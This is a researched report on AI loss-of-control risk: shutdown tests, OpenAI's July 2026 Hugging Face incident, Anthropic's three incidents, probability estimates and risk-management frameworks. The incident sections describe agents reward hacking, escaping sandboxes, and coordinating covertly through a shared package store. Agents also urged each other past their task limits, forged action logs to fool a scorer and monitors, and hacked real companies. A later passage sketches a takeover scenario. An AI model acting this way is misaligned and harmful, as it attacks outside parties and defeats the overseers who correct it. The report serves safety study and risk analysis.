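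Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave one older model several versions of the same dilemmas, in which it could keep its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. Fictional background made the model more likely to refuse. Asking it to act through a tool instead of answering in text raised the rate of harm, and making it discover the facts for itself lowered the rate.

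They also split the harmful-action rate into two parts:

harmful-action rate = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

A 5% rate of harm could come from a model that always reaches a decision and chooses harm one time in twenty, or from one that reaches a decision in only 10% of runs and chooses harm in half of those. In the simulated mailboxes, the low rates were mostly due to runs in which the model never reached a decision. A more capable model might reach a decision more often, so a low rate for a weak model is not very reassuring about a stronger one.

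Using recorded sessions with real developers makes tests more realistic. Biyani and colleagues asked two outside models how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. These sessions scored 0.79 on average after the shutdown exchange, about the same as the 0.81 for genuine records of deployed systems in another collection. The low rate of non-compliance in these sessions is therefore some of the better evidence about how models behave in ordinary coding work.

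However, the tests by Biyani and colleagues cover only some of the ways an agent could avoid shutdown. The agents were pursuing goals that a user had given them, and goals acquired in training might produce stronger resistance. Each test also began with a request to stop, so an agent that had manipulated its operator into never making one would count as fully compliant.

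## What did the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI found out only a week after the break-in ended. Unlike the self-preservation experiments, this happened on real systems, and nobody had designed the test to provoke misbehaviour.

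The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can attack software. Each agent had to break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, virtual computers that OpenAI meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do without them.

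### How did the agents reach Hugging Face?

The sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages. Agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another there and use flaws in the store to reach the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
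|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving notes and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the notes, and restarted its tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found Hugging Face users' login credentials | |
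| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Continued attacking OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, then admitted it publicly |

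The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned its own systems. Its staff found only the next day that some of the login credentials the agents had collected were ones Hugging Face had already replaced after the attack. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data.

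### Why did they do it?

OpenAI identified four causes. The first was *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as its designers intended. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it.

The second was persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were impossible, because the specified flaw gave no way of reaching the flag. An agent with a large budget and no solution could spend days looking for another way to pass.

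The third cause was unauthorised communication between agents, which let them combine discoveries that one agent alone probably would not have made. The fourth was that agents adopted one another's goals. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, noting in its reasoning that the task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued.

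None of this improved the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the new board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag. Much of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to fool that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flag.

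The outside investigators found that the agents' instructions clearly allowed them to exploit only the intended flaw. Ambiguous instructions are therefore a poor explanation here, although they explained much of the resistance in Palisade's shutdown test. However, Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt.

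### What did METR and Redwood find?

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

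Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A few refused to join. In one case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and invited objections. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulative, and the first dropped the idea, even though both were using a computer that agents had already broken into.

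Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some agents reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it. Others instead reported the misconduct on the message board to the agents responsible for it.

The investigators had more access than outsiders usually get, but it was still limited. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. Their task did not include judging OpenAI's safeguards or establishing how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

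The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This model had taken part in the attack, and it sometimes described the agents' conduct too charitably. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying but say they might not have noticed if it had. At least 7% of the records also contained false entries, because agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The false entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The broad account is still credible because the messages, the records and Hugging Face's findings support it, but the exact counts of motives and rare behaviours are less certain.

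### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest happened in April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

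These models did not break out of a sandbox. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company running the tests had left the connection open. The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's system was real, but it did not stop for that reason.
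- Claude Mythos 5 published a software package containing hidden malicious code, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks said it was 2026.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

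The research model was the newest of the three, so this could be a sign of progress. But each model faced a different test, and Anthropic is cautious about drawing that conclusion.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later account is more convincing because a false instruction explains why a model would mistake a real company for a simulated one, but not why it would carry on after recognising the mistake.

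Anthropic also tested whether rewarding cheating could produce this kind of behaviour. It trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked other simulated systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This supports OpenAI's explanation that training on flawed tasks contributed to the July attack, though it does not show how much it contributed.

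### Did OpenAI lose control?

OpenAI lost control of its agents for days before regaining it. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI began containing them on 19 and 20 July. On a literal reading of the EU Code, both this incident and the coding agent's deletion of a company's database were losses of control, but neither was under the international definition. The OpenAI incident also falls well short of what Apollo Research calls strict loss of control.

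Events never came close to the point where control could not be recovered. OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time, but did not know that it needed to. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the sensing part of the control loop failed, but the means of intervening still worked. Within hours of understanding the problem, staff disabled the message board and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Finding every copy of the research model took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything using that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

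Luck may also have helped. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The group that Hugging Face locked out the next day was much weaker than it had been a day earlier.

The agents were pursuing a task rather than their own survival. Some gave up their chance of passing to help the others. One volunteered for an experiment that might crash it permanently, and its record ends soon afterwards. Another was urged to end its run so that the group could learn about the scorer, and it wrote in its reasoning, "Sacrifice rational." An agent that valued its own survival above all else would probably not have agreed.

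An earlier case is less clear. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents that stored information on a public website in case someone shut them down. When an administrator began deleting pages, one agent made a backup it expected to last longer. The backup preserved the agents' work but would not have kept any of them running.

The July attack more strongly supports Omohundro's prediction that agents will gather resources useful for almost any goal. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 66 cited a general interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol produced that count and the investigators did not check it closely, but OpenAI also saw agents stop their own tasks to get access for the group.

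Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair description if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means a model developed malicious goals of its own.

### Another failure in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was doing a search task meant to use only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

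OpenAI had relied on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that this argument depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected the breach, but detection was not enough to stop it. OpenAI then paused work on its most capable models.

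This was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it announced tighter security in August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). By then the company had also acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia.

### Was July a warning shot?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. Transformer, an AI news publication, called it "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control". That description is reasonable if loss of control includes brief, recoverable cases, but the incident does not show that AI systems could keep control when people try to take it back.

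A sceptic could blame the July incident on poor security. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it has improved them using lessons from the incident. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the test when run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedies, limited access and circuit breakers, might well have prevented the attack.

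This is a strong argument that what happened in July was preventable, but even a hundredfold reduction in the rate of attacks may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did that month. If 5% of 30,000 agents would attack outside systems (both numbers are invented), a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 1,500 to 15, and one agent's message was enough to start the main board in July.

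A warning is useful only if the people who receive it understand it and act. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May, June and early July, but the leaders handling the July outage did not realise that agents were communicating or why it mattered. The Hugging Face incident had more effect. It led Anthropic to find its own cases, and by September OpenAI's monitoring flagged a breach within minutes. The failed shutdown shows that the response still lagged behind detection.

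Future failures may be harder to notice. The July agents overloaded a shared system, attacked another company and described what they were doing in reasoning that people could read. They worked hard to deceive an automated scorer but seldom tried to hide from humans. A model that tried to hide from humans might leave no such signs. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for up to three months even though no model was trying to hide them.

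## How likely is an unrecoverable loss of control, and why do experts disagree?

Nobody knows how likely an unrecoverable loss of control is. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) found no widely accepted estimate, and individual guesses run from practically zero to 99% or more. Worried and sceptical experts both cite OpenAI's July incident to support their views.

Their disagreement is easier to follow if the argument is split into steps. Leaving aside gradual disempowerment, an unrecoverable loss of control requires all five of these:

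1. AI systems become capable enough to stop people from regaining control.
2. Some of these systems are misaligned or malfunction.
3. They have, or gain, enough access to the world.
4. People fail to detect or stop them in time.
5. No feasible action afterwards restores human control.

The overall probability is the product of the five steps' probabilities, as long as each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. Giving every step 90% yields 59% overall, while 50% yields 3% and 20% yields 0.03%. People who differ moderately about each step can therefore reach very different overall estimates. The assumption about earlier steps matters because a system capable enough for the first step would also be better at gaining access and avoiding detection than any system people have dealt with so far.

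### Will AI become capable enough?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, sees no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) uses the board game Go as an example. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days, without studying any human games. Machines also have a hardware advantage, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. However, Go is a convenient example because a program can practise by playing itself millions of times, with a clear winner each time, and no system can practise taking control of a country that way.

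Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist, calls an AI takeover science fiction. He said in Seoul in October that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate people because AI improves gradually across many fields (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In his view, AI outside mathematics and software mostly reproduces knowledge that people have already accumulated. But software is a large exception, because the July agents used their software skills to break into other systems, and developers use AI's software skills to build the next generation of AI.

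In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control and that long autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, but they failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. The length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

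Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for days, and some of their projects outlasted the agents that had started them. This weakens the conclusion that agents could not sustain a long operation. It is still consistent with the half-hour figure, which measures how long a task would take a person, not how long a group of agents can keep working.

Another part of the February judgement has held up better. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems had shown persistence, the ability to keep running despite attempts to shut them down, only in certain laboratory settings. The agents that reached the internet in July still ran on OpenAI's own computers and did not copy themselves elsewhere, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), so OpenAI could still switch them off.

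### Will some systems be misaligned?

This step has the best evidence. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned a goal that earned full reward in training but was not the one its designers intended. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

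LeCun disputes that the July agents were misaligned. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Haggstrom in *Going rogue*, similarly blames people for creating a test that measured success by achieving an objective. LeCun's claim is hard to accept because outside investigators found that the instructions clearly allowed only one kind of attack. Buckley's explanation is more plausible, but he describes something close to Russell's King Midas problem, which is itself a form of misalignment.

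A better sceptical argument is that the July agents were trying to pass a test, and a system with such a narrow aim may have little reason to resist once people catch it. If so, misalignment could be common without often leading to the behaviour that the fourth and fifth steps require.

### Access, detection and recovery

Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent a disaster at the third step by giving each system only the access it needs. Stix and colleagues recommend this too, but they doubt it will last, because as systems become more useful, firms and governments will gain more by letting them act freely in sensitive places, and those that hold back may fall behind. The sceptics reply that badly controlled AI is bad for business, and the July incident gave AI companies a strong reason to restrict access.

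Developers of freely downloadable models cannot decide what access other people give those models. In November, Russell warned that such models could become a serious security threat within a year. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he was mainly worried about people using them to make biological weapons, but he also said that nobody can contain the software after its release. If such a model were misaligned, there would be no single way to shut down every copy.

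Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to notice a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. OpenAI's slow response in July supports this, although its monitoring caught the September breach within minutes.

People might also notice a problem but be unable to stop it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on a November lecture in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a government trying to shut down an AI system that resists. The system could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against one another. An ordinary person might be unable to tell whether AI, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble. Such confusion could plausibly delay a response, but the case is imagined, and people have often acted quickly in confusing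 emergencies.

The fifth step has the least direct evidence. People have regained control after every known incident, but none of those incidents involved a system capable of serious resistance. Sceptics can reasonably ask for a detailed account of how such a system would win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that a threat which is hard to conceive of need not be improbable, which is true but gives no reason to think the threat is probable.

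Extinction is harder to cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the collapse of civilisation would not by itself kill everyone, because people live in many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. In 2025 Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate as ways AI might cause extinction. They could neither show that AI would definitely be able to do it by any of these means nor rule it out.

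These arguments are less reassuring about control, since scattered survivors could not direct or shut down the AI systems that matter. Extinction caused by uncontrolled AI is one form of unrecoverable loss of control, which could also happen without anyone being killed. An unrecoverable loss of control is therefore at least as likely as extinction caused by uncontrolled AI, and could be much more likely.

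### Apollo's "state of vulnerability"

Stix and colleagues argue that society will probably reach a state of vulnerability, in which a loss of control would need only a trigger. People could create this state by giving capable systems more and more authority, or the systems could obtain access that nobody meant to give them.

Loss of control could start with either misalignment or what has been called *pure malfunction*, in which a system stops working as intended although nothing is wrong with its goals. For example, some users who asked early GPT models about one odd string of letters got an explanation of the word "distribute". The string was so rare in training that the models had never learned to use it.

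Even if researchers solved alignment, systems could still fail. A completely safe system would have to work without a serious malfunction for as long as it was in service, and nobody could prove beforehand that it would. Stix and colleagues conclude that, without a guarantee that no trigger will occur, "every deployment is a roll of the dice". The risk also changes whenever people upgrade the system or use it for something new.

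The claim about malfunctions is convincing for losses of control that people can reverse. If a well-aligned system running an electricity grid misread a faulty sensor and cut off a large region, the damage could be severe, but a system with good goals would have no reason to resist when engineers took over. To cause an unrecoverable loss, a malfunction would have to either do something irreversible, such as start a war, before anyone could respond, or disable so many important systems at once that people could not rebuild. If a malfunction gave the system harmful goals that it pursued competently, the result would be hard to distinguish from misalignment.

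Complicated systems can also fail in ways that no single fault explains. The sociologist Charles Perrow called such failures *normal accidents*, because he expected them wherever many parts interact closely and there is little time to step in. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this idea to what happened in July. On that view, better sandboxes would help, but some accidents would still happen.

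### Does "eventually" follow?

Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society could avoid a loss of control forever. If the risk each year is p and never changes, the chance of at least one loss of control in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of an unrecoverable loss of control stays at 1% a year, the chance that it happens at some point is 63% over a century and more than 99.99% over a thousand years. Any constant annual risk, however small, makes the event almost certain over a long enough period.

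But the risk need not stay constant. Suppose it is 1% a year for the first decade and then halves every ten years, as people learn to build safer systems. The risk never reaches zero, but the chance of ever losing control is only about 18%. The conclusion that control will eventually be lost follows only if the risk does not fall fast enough, and the argument does not establish that. Competition could keep the risk high or raise it, while experience and research could reduce it. People could also stop being vulnerable by taking access away again.

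The conclusion also covers more than unrecoverable losses. In this part of their argument, Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" for both bounded losses, which people can contain, and strict ones, which are permanent. A society could go through several bounded losses, learn from each, and never suffer a strict one, or it could suffer a strict one first.

Stix and colleagues reach their conclusion partly by applying the precautionary principle that people should assume the world is unsafe, since nobody can prove otherwise. That is a sensible way to plan for a disaster, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the disaster is. They give no numerical estimate, and they think society might be able to hold off a loss of control indefinitely with enough layers of protection.

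### What the two sides have said since July

MIRI believes that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". But it thinks governments could still prevent this with a sufficiently aggressive policy.

Russell is more hopeful about the technology. In the July podcast that Gardels quotes, he said that people might coexist with advanced AI indefinitely, and even flourish, if they work out how to build safety in from the start. He worries that companies are racing ahead before anyone has worked this out. One chief executive told him that governments would not step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive considered this the best case, because the alternative was a larger and perhaps irreversible disaster later.

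Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, wrote in August that the attack felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thought agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of AI systems running inside an AI company within another six months. Such a group might draw in newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on the company's AI, which could let the group seize power.

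Cotra's forecast covers only the first stage of this sequence, though it is often mistaken for a prediction of takeover within six months. The later stages depend on people continuing to hand over work without noticing anything wrong. "Halfway" is a judgement about how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents were, and nobody knows whether the second half is harder than the first.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that he had become convinced over the previous few months that safety work needed time to catch up. Veiga reports that he warned a swarm of agents could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months without more work on safeguards. He had in mind a more capable version of the group behind the July attack, according to Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take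 over the entire Internet’* (2026). Such a takeover would be extremely serious but not necessarily unrecoverable, because people might still regain control by disconnecting and wiping machines, though with enormous losses.

LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded" and that the summer's incidents were "totally preventable", because the sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, also blames the incidents on a failure to follow basic engineering practice. In the institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she adds that OpenAI benefits from presenting its models as having their own intentions, because this excuses the company and makes its product look powerful.

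Khlaaf and LeCun are probably right that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. But the company had strong reasons to test dangerous models carefully and didn't, which is evidence that people may also fail to take simple precautions with more capable systems later. Whether the July attack is reassuring depends mostly on how much one expects companies to learn from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor published their case in April 2025, before any of this. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute presents "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label allows for enormous effects. The recommendation could still be sound if the prediction proved wrong, because limited access and good monitoring would also be useful against highly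 autonomous systems.

### What surveys and forecasts have found

The best-known survey question about the risk comes from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer among 1,321 respondents was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

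The same paper describes an event at Harvard University where the audience answered a slightly different version of the question beforehand, giving a mean of 50.5%. People who choose to attend a talk on existential risk are probably more worried than most, but the new wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys may also have affected the answers.

A newer set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the catastrophe in question is one directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

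| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill so many people. The panel answered before the July attack became public, so its figures do not reflect it.

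Neither survey included a direct question about an unrecoverable loss of control. The 2023 question comes closer, but it also covers extinction caused by people using AI as a weapon. The panel's question leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

Researchers may also consider the risk real without worrying about it most. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reported that only 3% of researchers in an open-ended survey were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. This is compatible with the median of 5% in the 2023 survey, because someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about present harms.

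### How much are these numbers worth?

Such probabilities are weak evidence of the true risk, because there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a rate, and people giving estimates are often answering different questions. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the shorthand *p(doom)* can mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

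Estimates also differ in their time frames and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists estimates of extinction risk from researchers who work or have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk above 10% within a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Averaging the three figures would be meaningless because they don't share a time frame or conditions. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would mean about 1% a year, and 70% over three years about 33% a year.

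Small changes in a question's wording can also change the estimates a lot. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI researchers' median dates for two similar descriptions of AI that can do human work differed by more than 69 years. If wording matters that much for a fairly concrete milestone, it could easily move a probability estimate from 5% to 15% for something as vague as "severe disempowerment".

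Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Almost all gave loss of control as the most likely cause. Kauk does not treat their answers as independent judgements, because the models probably repeat published polls and other training data. Human experts read the same polls and talk to one another, so their estimates are not fully independent either.

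The numbers are more useful for comparison. When the same experts judge a catastrophe by 2100 to be five times as likely under rapid AI progress as under slow progress, many of their biases affect both answers and partly cancel out. Even if both figures are wrong, the comparison suggests that these experts think the pace of progress strongly affects the risk. Asking for a separate probability at each of the five steps would show whether people disagree about the technology or about how well institutions would respond.

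Forecasts of smaller events can also be checked. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Cotra's and Amodei's warnings about 2027 concern what AI systems will be able to do, so a year without an incident would not refute them. To test the warnings, developers would have to use properly isolated simulations to find out whether their agents could stay hidden from the people looking for them.

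## How does risk management work when applied to an AI system?

In risk management, an organisation works out what could go wrong, decides how much of that risk to accept, and reduces the rest. This work can start even though there is no agreed probability of an unrecoverable loss of control over AI. Airlines and nuclear power stations have practised risk management for decades, but AI developers have only recently begun to adopt it.

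### The cycle that other industries use

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the best-known general version, ISO 31000. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) gives guidelines that any organisation can apply to any kind of risk. The organisation first decides what it is examining and how much risk would be too much. It then goes through a cycle, shown here for a water company that stores chlorine:

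1. *Identify* the risk. A corroded valve could release gas near a school.
2. *Analyse* it. Engineers estimate how often valves corrode and how far the gas would spread.
3. *Evaluate* it. Managers compare the estimate with the limit they set at the start.
4. *Treat* it. The company replaces the valve, fits a gas detector or stores less chlorine.
5. *Monitor and review*. Inspectors check that the detector works, and the cycle restarts when something changes.

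Throughout the cycle, the company keeps records, consults the people affected and names who is responsible for each task. It sets the limit before seeing the estimate, because otherwise managers could always choose a limit that made the estimate acceptable. ISO offers the standard only as guidance, so no company can be certified to it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adapts the cycle to the most capable AI models and finds that developers still make fairly limited use of it.

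In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework specifically for AI, with four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) matches Map to identifying risks, Measure to analysing them and Manage to treating them. Govern covers who makes decisions and who checks them. ISO also tells organisations to assign roles and accountabilities, but NIST makes this a separate function. Campos and colleagues do the same, because AI companies face little regulation and their risk management is new. The July attack supports that choice. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in late June and let the test continue, and no rule obliged anyone to stop it.

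### Key risk indicators and key control indicators

Campos and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, wrote their framework for developers of the most capable models. A developer first states its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. (How to choose that amount is a separate problem.) The developer can't directly measure the probability that a model will cause a disaster, so it translates the tolerance into two things it can measure.

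A *key risk indicator* is a measure of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A *key control indicator* is a measure of how well a safeguard works, such as how often a filter stops a forbidden request. The developer decides in advance what level the control indicator must reach if the risk indicator reaches a certain level. In an invented example from the paper, a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark requires a particular standard of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer cannot meet that standard, it pauses development.

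Any two of the three quantities determine the third. Once a developer knows its risk tolerance, it can use its model's hacking score to work out how strong its safeguards must be, or use its best available safeguards to work out how capable a model it may build. Campos and colleagues think developers usually have to start from their safeguards, because few exist against the gravest risks.

An indicator is useful only if someone has worked out how it relates to harm. Campos and colleagues propose that developers write out each route to harm step by step, then ask experts how a given test result would change the odds of each step. For example, experts might say which tasks a model must master before a criminal group becomes ten percentage points more likely to get malicious software into a large company. By contrast, Future of Life Institute (2025) describes one developer whose limit for loss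 of control is a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone can check that number, but a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and it is unclear what chance of losing control that implies.

The framework also covers dangers that nobody has listed. In *open-ended red teaming*, testers explore the model without a fixed set of risks in mind. They might find that a model that learned nothing dangerous in training becomes dangerous when a user gives it long documents to read.

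Each risk has an owner, a senior manager who must keep it within the limit. A chief risk officer advises and challenges the owners but owns no risks, because someone with a product to release has a reason to underestimate its dangers. The board oversees the owners and the chief risk officer, and auditors report to the board. A *risk register* lists every risk with its owner, indicators, safeguards and planned actions.

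Campos and colleagues want most of this work finished before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as a release approaches. Measurement continues during training because an AI system, unlike an aircraft that has yet to fly, could be dangerous already by escaping its developer's control.

The framework's weak point is that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard keeps risk below the tolerance, as Campos and colleagues acknowledge. They also distinguish showing that a model cannot do harm from showing that a model capable of harm will not do it. In early 2025, they knew of no process that gave strong assurance of the second for large language models. Evaluators have still adopted the paired indicators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, uses them to judge companies'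 published policies.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a risk management framework in July 2025 and a second version in July 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the first version as a system of *yellow lines*, which are early warnings, and *red lines*, which are limits. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight. A model that crosses a red line can face restrictions on its development or release.

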